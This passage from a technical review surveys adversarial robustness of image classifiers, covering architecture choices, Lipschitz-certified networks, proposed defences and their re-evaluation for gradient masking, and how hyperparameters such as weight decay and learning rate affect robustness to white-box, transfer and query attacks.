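| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated pictures | 70.69 | 71.07 | 0.38 |

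The last gain is 38 of the 10,000 test pictures, which is less than the standard error of either accuracy. The ordinary network's score also matches the figure published earlier by the group that introduced this training method, so different groups may have trained the two networks. A redesign seems to help small networks most. With a million generated pictures, the redesigned WideResNet-28-10 slightly outperformed an ordinary WideResNet-70-16, which has seven times as many parameters.

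The redesigned WideResNet-70-16 has 30, 31 and 10 blocks in its three stages instead of 11 in each, and its layers are about 16% narrower. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' preference for depth.

### Why smooth activations help

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. SiLU multiplies each value x by 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and its slope rises only from about 0.45 at x = −0.1 to 0.55 at x = 0.1. PGD uses the slope of the loss at one point to choose its next step. If that step pushes many ReLU units across the jump, the gradient computed beforehand poorly predicts the loss afterwards.

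Smooth activation functions make the gradient change gradually, so the training attack can find more damaging perturbations. A parameter update computed at one perturbation is also more likely to reduce the loss at nearby ones. Danskin's theorem, which justifies the update, assumes a continuous gradient.

Peng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. GELU, another smooth function, raised robust accuracy on ImageNet by 2.5 points, while PReLU, which learns a slope for negative values but keeps the kink, lowered it by 0.2. Smooth gradients also help the attacker at test time, so the gain is unlikely to come from gradient masking.

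Huang and colleagues nevertheless kept ReLU, because smooth functions did better only under certain training settings. The important setting was whether weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero at every update, also applied to the scale and shift parameters of batch normalisation. This is probably because weight decay shrinks the values entering the activation function. SiLU is almost a straight line near zero, so the network loses some ability to represent complicated functions, whereas ReLU keeps the same shape at every scale. Peng and colleagues regard exempting these parameters as the correct practice, and found smooth functions beneficial when they did so.

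The two groups also disagree about SE. Huang and colleagues found that the standard version lowered accuracy under C&W from 55.07% to 54.52%, and that it helped only after they added a connection that bypasses it. Peng and colleagues found that the standard version helps unless its side network is very small. With a side network of the same relative size as Huang and colleagues', they measured a gain of half a point. The main networks differed in size and block type, and the two groups used different attacks, so both results may be right for their own settings.

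### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

A vision transformer cuts a picture into small patches and uses attention, an operation that lets the representation of each patch draw on every other patch. Convolutions combine only neighbouring values. Transformers had already done well on ImageNet, but convolutional networks remained ahead on CIFAR-10 until the record-setting network of Wu and colleagues. Its 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack came from a larger model and much longer training as well as from the change of architecture:

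| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| WideResNet-70-16, redesigned by Peng and colleagues | 2,000 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

The closest comparison is between WideResNet-70-16 and the smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, at 2,000 epochs. The transformer was only 0.62 points more robust, but it had a third of the parameters and used 56% of the computation per image. Part of its lead in robustness came from tuning the weight β in the TRADES loss. The table uses β = 3 for ViT-B/2. With β = 5, the best value for WideResNets in earlier work, it scored 70.98% under attack, only 0.29 points ahead. Its advantage in clean accuracy is larger. With β = 2, it reached 95.21%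 on clean images and 71.22% under attack.

The final ViT-L/2 was 3.66 points more robust than the ViT-B/2 at 2,000 epochs, but it took about 16 times as long to train, judging by the speeds that Wu and colleagues report. The scaling law for WideResNets predicts a gain of roughly three points for that much extra computation. A convolutional network might therefore have achieved most of this improvement too, although nobody in these studies trained a WideResNet for as long.

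Transformers also depend heavily on generated images. Trained for 1,000 epochs on the original CIFAR-10 images alone, ViT-B/2 reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. When generated images made up 90% of the training data, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results of earlier transformers to overfitting.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, also matters. ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for WideResNets, so Wu and colleagues used a newer optimiser called Lion. Switching a WideResNet-28-10 to Lion raised its robust accuracy by 0.11 points, so the optimiser alone is unlikely to explain the transformers' lead.

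Comparisons that use one training recipe for every network can be misleading. When Peng and colleagues trained the transformer Swin-T on ImageNet with their fast method, it kept 18.49% accuracy at 4/255, well below the ordinary ResNet-50. They attributed this result to the recipe. With more suitable training, the transformer XCiT-L12 reached 47.60% under AutoAttack on ImageNet, close to the 48.94% of their redesigned convolutional network with the same number of parameters.

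### Black-box attackers

The studies above all assume an attacker who can compute the network's gradients. An attacker without that access succeeds much less often against an adversarially trained network, whatever its block design. *RobustBlack* (2024) compares black-box attacks on two ResNet-50s, one trained ordinarily and one trained robustly. Admix, a transfer-based attack, succeeded 99.95% of the time against the ordinary network and 2.54% against the robust one. TREMBA, the most successful attack listed against the robust network, succeeded 3.56% of the time.

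Both networks have the same architecture, so the difference comes from training. When attacks succeed less than 4% of the time, a better architecture has little left to improve. White-box attacks still fool the most robust CIFAR-10 networks on about a quarter of the test pictures, which leaves room for a redesign to gain one to three points. The choice of architecture can therefore matter in a white-box test but make almost no difference to a company whose attackers can only send queries or rely on transfer.

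### Limiting sensitivity by construction

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to the perturbations it finds, but it does not prove that no others exist. Lipschitz networks provide such a proof through the way their layers are built. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. For a network f that turns a picture into a list of scores, and any two pictures x and x′,

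‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂

The constants of successive layers multiply. If each of 20 layers can double a change, the whole network might magnify it by 2²⁰, or about a million. The true factor is usually smaller, but calculating it exactly is impractical for a large network. Designers avoid the problem by giving every layer a constant of at most 1, so the product is also at most 1.

One method is to normalise a layer by dividing its weights by the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. If a layer scales one direction by 3 and another by 0.6, normalising it changes these factors to 1 and 0.2. Ten such layers would shrink a signal in the second direction by a factor of about ten million, so the network could hardly use it. An orthogonal layer avoids this by preserving the length of every input, as a rotation does.

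The certificate follows in a few steps. Let the margin M be the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. If an attacker changes the picture by δ, the list of scores changes by some vector v whose length is at most L‖δ‖₂. The attacker does best by lowering the top score and raising the runner-up's by the same amount, a, and leaving the other scores alone. The length of v is then √(a² + a²) = √2·a, and the margin falls by 2a, which is √2 times the length of v. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as √2·L‖δ‖₂ is smaller than M, or

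‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2·L)

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5/1.414, or about 0.35. At that distance, the attacker could at most lower the top score by 0.25 and raise the runner-up by 0.25, producing a tie. Every other class starts further behind, so it needs a larger change.

This calculation uses only the scores the network already computes. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, that a certificate therefore takes a single forward pass. Methods that train with bound propagation usually need a separate verifier afterwards.

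### Why the certificate misses the usual budget

A radius of 0.35 covers far less than the standard CIFAR-10 threat model, whose ℓ∞ budget allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 1.74. A network with L = 1 would need a margin of at least 2.46 to certify an image against every such change. A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.35 guarantees protection only against ℓ∞ changes of up to about 1.6/255, a fifth of the usual budget.

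The gap widens with image size. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.66/255. The network may well resist changes beyond the certified radius, but the certificate does not prove that it does.

### Does the constraint reduce expressiveness?

Capping L does not by itself lower clean accuracy, although a common objection to Lipschitz networks is that limiting their sensitivity also limits the functions they can represent. Dividing all the scores of an ordinary network with L = 1,000 by 1,000 gives a network with L = 1 that makes exactly the same predictions. However, the division also shrinks a margin of 5 to 0.005, which gives a certified radius of only 0.0035. The difficulty is to classify accurately while keeping margins large relative to L.

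Training choices determine part of the trade-off between accuracy and certified radius. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which applies Lipschitz networks to labelling every pixel, sets the balance through the temperature, a number that multiplies the scores before the loss turns them into probabilities. With two classes and a margin of 0.5, a temperature of 1 gives the correct class a probability of 62%, so training keeps increasing the margin. A temperature of 10 gives it 99.3%, so enlarging the margin would barely lower the loss, and training concentrates on pictures the network still gets wrong. Raising the temperature therefore favours accuracy over large certified radii.

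The layers impose a stricter limit because each one must satisfy the constraint separately, so standard components have to change. Concatenating the outputs of N branches can magnify a change by √N, so the segmentation network divides the result by √N. When it adds branches together, it divides by N, so a residual block, which adds two branches, must halve the sum. If the branches do not respond to a change in the same way, the output is less sensitive than the constraint allows. Batch normalisation subtracts the average and divides by the spread of the values. The division can magnify small differences, so the network omits it.

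ReLU causes a similar loss of information because it maps both −3 and −1 to 0. Taking the absolute value keeps them distinct, as 3 and 1, but makes −1 and 1 the same.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses a variant of the absolute value in a network designed to reach much larger sizes. It also drops convolutions, which are hard to make orthogonal because neighbouring outputs share inputs. Instead, the network shifts some feature maps horizontally or vertically to bring information from neighbouring positions together, then mixes the channels at each position with an orthogonal matrix. A shift only moves values, so it does not magnify changes.

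Training must keep these matrices orthogonal, which an ordinary gradient step would not do. Hu and colleagues therefore use an update procedure that produces only orthogonal matrices. In two dimensions, this would be like changing a rotation's angle instead of adjusting the four entries of its matrix separately.

Hu and colleagues train Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and improve certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at an ℓ2 radius of 1. They also report the best clean and certified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Accuracy kept improving with size, which suggests that the layers of earlier Lipschitz networks had not reached a fundamental limit. This does not show how much the Lipschitz constraint still reduces accuracy, which would require a comparison with an unconstrained network of the same size and training.

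### Components added to adversarially trained networks

MeanSparse and activation scaling both modify the values inside a network, but they build on adversarial training. *MeanSparse* (2024) proposes adding an operation before each activation function of a trained network. An engineer first measures the mean and standard deviation of each channel's values on the training images. The operation then replaces any value close enough to its channel's mean with that mean. If a channel has a mean of 2 and the threshold is 0.2, a value of 2.1 becomes 2, while 2.5 stays the same. The idea is that small variations around the mean contribute little to accuracy, but an attacker can exploit them.

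The output is constant within that range, so its gradient is zero and gives gradient-based attacks no information. That may be why the defence's apparent gain on the WideResNet-94-16 disappeared under the adaptive attack recorded on RobustBench.

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, insert a small module called A3 near the end of a network. It sorts the channels into two groups with a learned mask and computes

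f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

where s₁ is the total size of the values in all channels and s₂ is the total in the masked ones. The module multiplies the masked channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 100, f is about 0.67, so the masked channels shrink to 33% of their size and the rest to 67%. During training, the module also produces an amplified version, with factors of 1 + f and 2 − f. An extra loss term penalises the network if the attenuated version does worse on an attacked picture than the amplified version does on the clean one. The deployed network uses only the attenuated version.

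Gonçalves and colleagues tested A3 with three forms of adversarial training, two architectures and three datasets. They also switched the module off in a finished ResNet-18, which makes it possible to separate its effect during training from its effect in use:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without A3 | 85.04 | 49.12 | 44.28 |
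| Trained with A3, then switched off | 85.11 | 51.56 | 46.72 |
| Trained and used with A3 | 84.37 | 58.66 | 47.28 |

With the module off, 2.4 of the three points gained under AutoAttack remain. Most of the real improvement therefore seems to come from the added loss terms, which makes A3 more a training method than an architectural defence. Switching the module on adds seven points under PGD but only about half a point under AutoAttack, most likely because the module mainly makes the network harder for PGD to attack without removing many adversarial examples.

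Replacing the soft mask with a hard threshold had a similar effect, lowering accuracy by 6.4 points under PGD but by less than half a point under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues argue that the model does not rely on gradient masking, since accuracy falls steadily as attacks grow stronger and Square Attack is less effective than the gradient-based attacks. These results make severe masking unlikely but don't rule out partial masking.

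The results come from the module's own developers, so outside researchers still need to test the three-point gain with an adaptive attack. The gain is also modest compared with the 6.2 points that weight averaging added to a ResNet-18 with nearly the same starting accuracy in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

### Claims of robustness without adversarial training

In *First Line of Defense*, Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025) changed only the first layer of a network. For a ResNet-20, a small network for CIFAR-10, they enlarged the layer's grid of weights from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15, increased its channels from 16 to 256 and added a step that keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. They intended the layer to average out an attacker's changes before they reached the rest of the network.

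Without adversarial training, the new layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.41% to 55.14% at a perturbation budget of 1/255, but lowered clean accuracy from 91.26% to 83.09%. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 50.49% accuracy at 8/255, though it is a different network. On ImageNet, Suresh and colleagues found that the layer could not make the model robust by itself, and they combined it with adversarial training.

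The results also give some reason to suspect gradient masking. The modified ResNet-20 scored 59.56% under one-step FGSM and 59.98% under 40-step PGD, although more steps should make the attack stronger. The modified VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 show the same reversal. The differences are small, and AutoAttack lowered the scores further, but an adaptive attack would be a better test of the remaining robustness.

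Such a test exposed a weakness in "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that had appeared to withstand several leading attacks. It gives the network noisy versions of an image at several resolutions and combines the representations from several layers into one answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found that the randomness and the combining step caused severe gradient masking. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, standard adaptive techniques reduced the defence's accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

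An earlier version of the re-evaluation had a bug that produced perturbations ten times larger than the defence allowed. Zhang and colleagues fixed the bug, revised their claims and added results from a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. The defence still failed when perturbations stayed within the allowed size.

### Oscillatory predictive learning

The most ambitious recent claim is in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, by Habibi, Ziu and two colleagues. Their method, oscillatory predictive learning, reached 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a randomised version of AutoAttack, averaged over five training runs. No adversarially trained network discussed so far scored as high, and they estimate that the WideResNet-94-16 that reached 73.71% took 358 times as much computation to train.

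The network represents each position in a picture with a set of oscillators, each a point on a circle. At every step, the input and the neighbouring oscillators move each point round the circle, and the network repeats this three times in each of three layers. This is meant to let neighbours correct an oscillator that has been disturbed. The network first trains without labels, by predicting its representation of one altered view of a picture from another. It then trains on labelled pictures in the ordinary way. Neither stage uses adversarial examples.

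The oscillator network and the predictive stage both appear to contribute to robustness. Under the same attack, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 0.31% accuracy without the predictive stage and 0.17% with it. The oscillator network kept 64.98% without the stage and 76.63% with it.

Judging by the paper's own tests, the headline number overstates robustness. Because the oscillators start in random positions, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws. This version contains two attacks instead of the usual four. When they built adversarial examples on a separate ResNet-50 and transferred them, accuracy fell to 70.59%. The attack without access to the network's gradients therefore did more damage than the one with access, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger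 adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further.

Predictive training also appears to add less under the transferred attack. Without it, the oscillator network kept 67.05% accuracy, so the benefit was 3.5 points, compared with 11.7 under the randomised AutoAttack. The white-box attack was stronger than the transferred one on the network without the predictive stage, as expected. The predictive stage may therefore have made the network harder to attack through its gradients as well as somewhat more robust.

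Other checks are more favourable. Accuracy under PGD fell steadily with more steps, to 76.10% after 100, and was 81.81% under Square Attack, so the network does not show the most obvious symptom of gradient masking. But moving the oscillators from a circle to a sphere in four dimensions cut robust accuracy to 0.03%, even though clean accuracy rose from 86.81% to 92.06%. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions let perturbations escape the pull of neighbouring oscillators. The same pattern could also appear if gradients are harder for an attack to follow on the circle.

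The paper's list of experiments also includes two runs with the same stated settings but robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%. Either an unlisted setting differed, or training is less reliable than the five main runs suggest.

The method's developers ran all of these tests. A version with fixed starting positions scored 76.81% under the same two-attack protocol, and because it has no random component, outsiders could run the full AutoAttack on it directly. Another informative test would be to transfer adversarial examples from the four-dimensional version, whose gradients clearly lead to successful attacks.

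## Hyperparameter tuning

Engineers usually tune hyperparameters to raise clean accuracy. In adversarial training, the same settings also affect how robust the network becomes, and a few extra hyperparameters control the attack. Some researchers propose tuning as a defence on its own, with no adversarial examples in training. The evidence that tuning improves adversarial training is much stronger than the evidence that tuning can replace it.

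### Settings that control the training attack

The engineer must choose the training attack's perturbation budget and the share of each batch it alters. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) varied both in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*. They trained ten networks for each of 50 combinations on MNIST and 50 on SVHN, then tested every network with PGD at a fixed budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for SVHN.

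Robust accuracy tended to rise with both settings up to a point and then fell sharply. Duesterwald and colleagues attribute the fall to networks too small to fit such heavily altered images. On SVHN, the results had several separate peaks, so an engineer who adjusts one setting at a time could get stuck at a low peak. But some of the peaks may be artefacts, because the plots interpolate between only 50 tested points.

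They then searched for the most robust network within a limit on the loss of clean accuracy. A grid search with 50 training runs found these combinations:

| Dataset | Limit on clean loss (points) | Share of adversarial examples (%) | Training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary training | 0 | None | 99.8 | 17.6 |
| MNIST | No limit | 86 | 0.49 | 97.4 | 93.4 |
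| MNIST | 1.6 | 49 | 0.22 | 98.0 | 92.7 |
| SVHN | Ordinary training | 0 | None | 99.3 | 0.4 |
| SVHN | No limit | 48 | 0.049 | 70.9 | 40.0 |
| SVHN | 14 | 22 | 0.032 | 85.6 | 38.3 |

On SVHN, the limit raised clean accuracy by 14.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by only 1.7 points. An engineer who looked at robust accuracy alone would have chosen the network with much lower clean accuracy. The test used only PGD, so a stronger attack might change these figures.

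Duesterwald and colleagues kept the number of attack steps fixed, at up to 40. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, tried 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps in a study of 19,208 configurations that took about 50,000 GPU hours. They wanted to know whether training with an attack that needs little compute could identify good settings for training with one that needs a lot.

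On ImageNet, the errors after adversarial training with fewer attack steps had a correlation above 0.95 with the errors after training with 20 steps at the same hyperparameters, so the shorter attacks could be used to compare settings. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the correlation stayed above 0.8 for five and ten steps but dropped as low as 0.53 for a single step, probably because of catastrophic overfitting. Mendes and colleagues built an automatic tuner that tries many settings with few attack steps and uses the full attack only on the promising ones. On SVHN, it found equally good settings 2.1 times as fast as a version that saved time only by cutting the number of epochs.

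They also studied training on clean pictures first and switching to adversarial training later, a common way to save computation. Using different learning rates, momentum and batch sizes in the two phases lowered the best achievable clean error by 9% on average and the best adversarial error by 5%, so an adversarial error of 50% would fall to 47.5%. The reductions of up to 80% and 43% reported in the abstract include cases where the settings for the clean phase were poor to begin with. All the networks trained for 16 epochs or fewer, much less than a typical robust network, so the gains may differ in a full run.

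### Weight decay, batch size and normalisation

Settings unrelated to the attack can matter even more. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) listed the settings used in 21 published methods for CIFAR-10 and found little consistency. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, and weight decay was 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005.

They then trained a WideResNet-34-10 with different values of weight decay and changed nothing else:

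| Training method | Weight decay | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under ten-step PGD (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| PGD | 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| PGD | 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| TRADES | 0.0002 | 84.50 | 54.60 | 50.94 |
| TRADES | 0.0005 | 84.04 | 57.41 | 53.83 |

With PGD training, the highest of the three weight decay values gives 5.8 points more accuracy under AutoAttack than the lowest. Clean accuracy changes by less than 0.3 points, so tuning weight decay on clean accuracy would give no reason to prefer any of them.

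Robust overfitting, which starts earlier when weight decay is low, explains part of this. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Pang and colleagues also cut the learning rate early, before overfitting began, and a weight decay of 0.0005 still gave the most robust network. Their plots of the decision boundary suggest that stronger weight decay leaves more distance between each image and the boundary.

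Batch size interacts with the learning rate. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 while leaving the learning rate at 0.1 reduced accuracy under ten-step PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%. A larger batch means fewer updates per epoch, and raising the learning rate in proportion, to 0.4, brought accuracy back to 55.49%. Varying batch size alone would therefore exaggerate its importance.

Batch normalisation normally uses the average and spread of the current batch during training, and stored running averages afterwards. In adversarial training, the attack also has to run the network and could use either. Using the stored averages for the attack raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points on six architectures and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points. Pang and colleagues suggest that this is because, when the attack uses the current batch instead, every attack step also updates the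 stored averages, so half-finished adversarial examples contaminate the values used after training.

The optimiser also had a large effect. A ResNet-18 kept 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. With Adam, an adaptive optimiser that scales the step for each parameter separately, it kept 44.04%. Pang and colleagues tried only one initial learning rate for Adam, so better tuning might narrow the gap. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports 45% robust accuracy at 8/255 for SGD with momentum and 34% for RMSprop, another adaptive method. SGD is not better for every architecture, since the record-setting vision transformer did badly with it and needed the Lion optimiser.

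Several other tricks made little difference. Gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training changed accuracy under AutoAttack by less than half a point, and label smoothing added at most 0.8 points. Ending each training attack early gave misleading results. It raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.52% to 86.56% and barely changed its accuracy under ten-step PGD, but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 46.04%.

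### Comparisons with unequal settings

Weight decay, which many papers mention only in passing, can change whether TRADES or PGD training looks better. Under AutoAttack, TRADES leads by 2.2 points when both use a weight decay of 0.0002 and by 1.6 points when both use 0.0005. Its lead grows to 5.1 points when TRADES uses 0.0005 and PGD training uses 0.0002. With the values swapped, PGD training leads by 1.25 points.

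Rice and colleagues found that PGD training with early stopping could match TRADES, but they used a weight decay of 0.0005, whereas the original TRADES code used 0.0002. Pang and colleagues conclude that those PGD networks performed well partly because of better settings, so early stopping probably deserves less credit than it received.

Changing one method's weight decay made a larger difference than the gaps between the top methods on the leaderboard. Pang and colleagues list the four leading published entries among methods without extra data, which scored between 52.84% and 53.74% under AutoAttack. When they retrained TRADES on a WideResNet-34-20, raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased its score from 50.59% to 54.39%, above all four. The standard deviation across five runs of a smaller network was only 0.10 points, so luck does not explain the increase.

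A recipe recommended for CIFAR-10 in 2020 used a batch size of 128, SGD with momentum, a weight decay of 0.0005, stored averages for normalisation during the attack, and possibly mild label smoothing. Later recipes have added weight averaging, which Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark combines with label smoothing. The strongest CIFAR-10 networks now train for thousands of epochs on mostly generated images, and the best weight decay may be different under those conditions.

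Using the same training recipe for every method removes the most obvious unfairness, but a recipe that suits one method can put another at a disadvantage. Kaulen and colleagues addressed this in certified training by tuning each method's settings separately. Doing the same for adversarial training would also be fairer, but each trial requires a full training run.

### Tuning without adversarial examples

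Hyperparameters such as the optimiser also affect the robustness of networks trained only on clean images. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, 2023) found that networks trained with SGD had smaller Lipschitz constants and resisted perturbations much better than those trained with adaptive methods, at nearly the same clean accuracy.

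The choice of optimiser affects robustness much less than adversarial training does. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* reports a summary score for ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-10, which ranged across optimisers from 0.02 to 0.06 for ordinary networks and from 0.22 to 0.26 for adversarially trained ones. SGD's advantage is also not consistent, since plain SGD, without momentum, had the lowest score of the ordinary networks.

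Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, set the more modest goal of resisting black-box attackers. They considered transfer-based attackers, who use substitute networks called surrogates, and query-based attackers, who see the target's scores. Their main finding is that defending against the two attacks requires opposite settings.

### How the learning rate affects smoothness

Suppose that near a minimum the loss is (s/2)θ², where θ is a single network parameter and s measures how sharply the loss curves. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηs. If s is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so every step overshoots by more than the last and training cannot stay near the minimum. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature is below 20 with a learning rate of 0.1, or below 20,000 with a learning rate of 0.0001.

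Real training is noisier than this, but research that Zimmer and Karame cite also shows that low learning rates tend to lead to sharp minima. Larger batches and weaker weight decay make sharp minima more likely too. A loss that curves sharply as the parameters change tends to curve sharply as the input picture changes. Zimmer and Karame found that lowering the learning rate increased the second kind of curvature on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. They call a network smooth when this curvature is low.

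Smoothness should help against queries. Let c be the increase in loss that the attacker needs, g the length of the gradient with respect to the picture, and σ the largest curvature. The smallest successful change then has an ℓ2 norm of at least

c/g − 2σc²/g³

With c = 1 and g = 2, the formula gives 0.375 for a curvature of 0.5 and 0.125 for a curvature of 1.5. An attacker may therefore succeed with a much smaller change when the loss is more curved. The formula applies to every attacker, including one who knows the whole network, and does not depend on queries.

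For transfer, what matters is whether the surrogate and the target have similar gradients. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, approximate the rise in the target's loss, for an ℓ2 budget ε, as

ε · g · cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. At a cosine of 1 the transferred change does as much damage as a white-box one, at 0.25 it does a quarter as much, and at 0 it does none. Zimmer and Karame compared targets with a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1. The median cosine was around 0.25 for targets trained at high learning rates and approached zero at low ones.

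They also claim to prove that less smooth targets have a lower upper bound on the probability of transfer, but their formula implies the opposite. The target's term in the bound is a fraction whose denominator contains −σε², so greater curvature makes the denominator smaller and the bound larger. Lower gradient similarity does reduce the bound, but only slightly. If similarity fell from 0.25 to 0, the factor containing it would drop from 1.79 to 1.71. The claim that transfer and query robustness conflict therefore depends on the measured gradients and the experiments.

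### One network at different learning rates

Most of the experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs. Zimmer and Karame changed one setting at a time and averaged three runs. They attacked 1,000 test images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The transfer attack, Common Weakness, used ten surrogate models of various architectures, all trained with default settings. The query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries per image, a tenth of what AutoAttack allows.

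| Learning rate | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under transfer attack (%) | Accuracy under query attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.1 (default) | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 93 | 0 | 26 |

Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raises accuracy under transfer attacks by 48 points, but it halves accuracy under query-based attacks and lowers clean accuracy by 12 points. The benefit against transfer attacks appears only at very low rates, since lowering the rate to 0.01 adds just one point.

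Accuracy under queries is noisy. The default configuration appears in four experiments, one for each setting, and its accuracy ranges from 26% to 34%. The fall to 13% is well outside that range, but differences of a few points mean little.

Changing the other settings also raised transfer robustness. Reducing weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.000004 raised accuracy under transfer from 0% to 41%, and increasing the batch size to 2,048 raised it to 27%. Increasing weight decay to 0.01 lowered accuracy under queries from 28% to 16% and raised accuracy under transfer from 0% to 11%. These results are harder to explain with the theory, because such strong weight decay should make the network smoother, and so better against queries and no better against transfer. The drop under queries may be due to the network having become much less accurate, at 79% on clean pictures. The gain under transfer is what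 we would expect if transferred examples fail whenever the target differs enough from the surrogates, in either direction.

The effect is weaker on ImageNet. Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 11% to 20%, but lowered clean accuracy from 69% to 47% and accuracy under query-based attacks from 34% to 12%.

### The search for a compromise

Zimmer and Karame used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm, to balance robustness to the two attacks. It started with 20 random configurations, kept the best, combined and altered their settings to produce new ones, and repeated the process. Five generations gave 100 configurations. The objectives were to maximise clean accuracy and the lower of the two robust accuracies, so a network could not do well by resisting only one attack.

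The chosen configuration for a single network reached 87% clean accuracy, 51% under transfer attacks and 30% under query attacks. It used a learning rate of about 0.13, a batch size of 1,024 and a weight decay of only 0.00002. The learning rate was slightly above the default, which seems to contradict the advice to lower it, but the learning rate divided by the batch size was about a sixth of its default value, and the learning rate times the weight decay was about a nineteenth. According to the research behind the theory, both reductions should make the network less smooth.

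The network found by the search was 51 points more accurate than the default network under transfer attacks and 4 points more accurate under query attacks, though the second gain is within the noise. Its clean accuracy was 8 points lower, about the same loss that adversarial training usually causes on CIFAR-10.

Zimmer and Karame report only the differences between their network's scores and those of an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network was 1 point less accurate on clean images, 18 points more accurate under transfer attacks and 38 points more accurate under query attacks, which puts its scores at 86%, 69% and 68%. Its accuracy under query attacks was more than double that of their network. JPEG compression, a reactive defence that compresses each picture before classification, scored 85%, 35% and 30%.

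They argue for tuning mainly because it saves compute. They report that the recommended settings cut training from an average of 186 epochs to 41, while adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU hours per model. By the count used earlier, an epoch of ten-step PGD training takes about 7.7 times as much compute as an ordinary epoch. 200 such epochs therefore take as much compute as 1,530 ordinary ones, or about 37 times as much as a single 41-epoch run with settings that someone has already found.

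If the search's 100 runs also averaged 41 epochs, the search would take 4,100 epochs, more than twice the computation of that adversarial training run. Tuning saves computation only if the settings carry over to many networks. They may not carry over well, since the four configurations that Zimmer and Karame recommend for different systems have learning rates from 0.0017 to 0.14 and batch sizes of 32 or 1,024.

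### Ensembles and distributed training

Zimmer and Karame also tuned systems that average the outputs of several networks. In a deep ensemble, every network trains on the full dataset from a different random start. In their distributed systems, each network trains on a separate part of the data, as might happen when several organisations cannot share their records. Each part contains either a random mix of classes or a deliberately uneven one.

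Their summary compares the tuned systems with an average over all the settings they had tried. The table below instead compares each system with the same number of networks at the default settings. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under transfer and accuracy under queries:

| System | Default settings (%) | After the search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 95 / 0 / 26 | 87 / 51 / 30 |
| Seven networks, full data | 96 / 0 / 40 | 90 / 47 / 46 |
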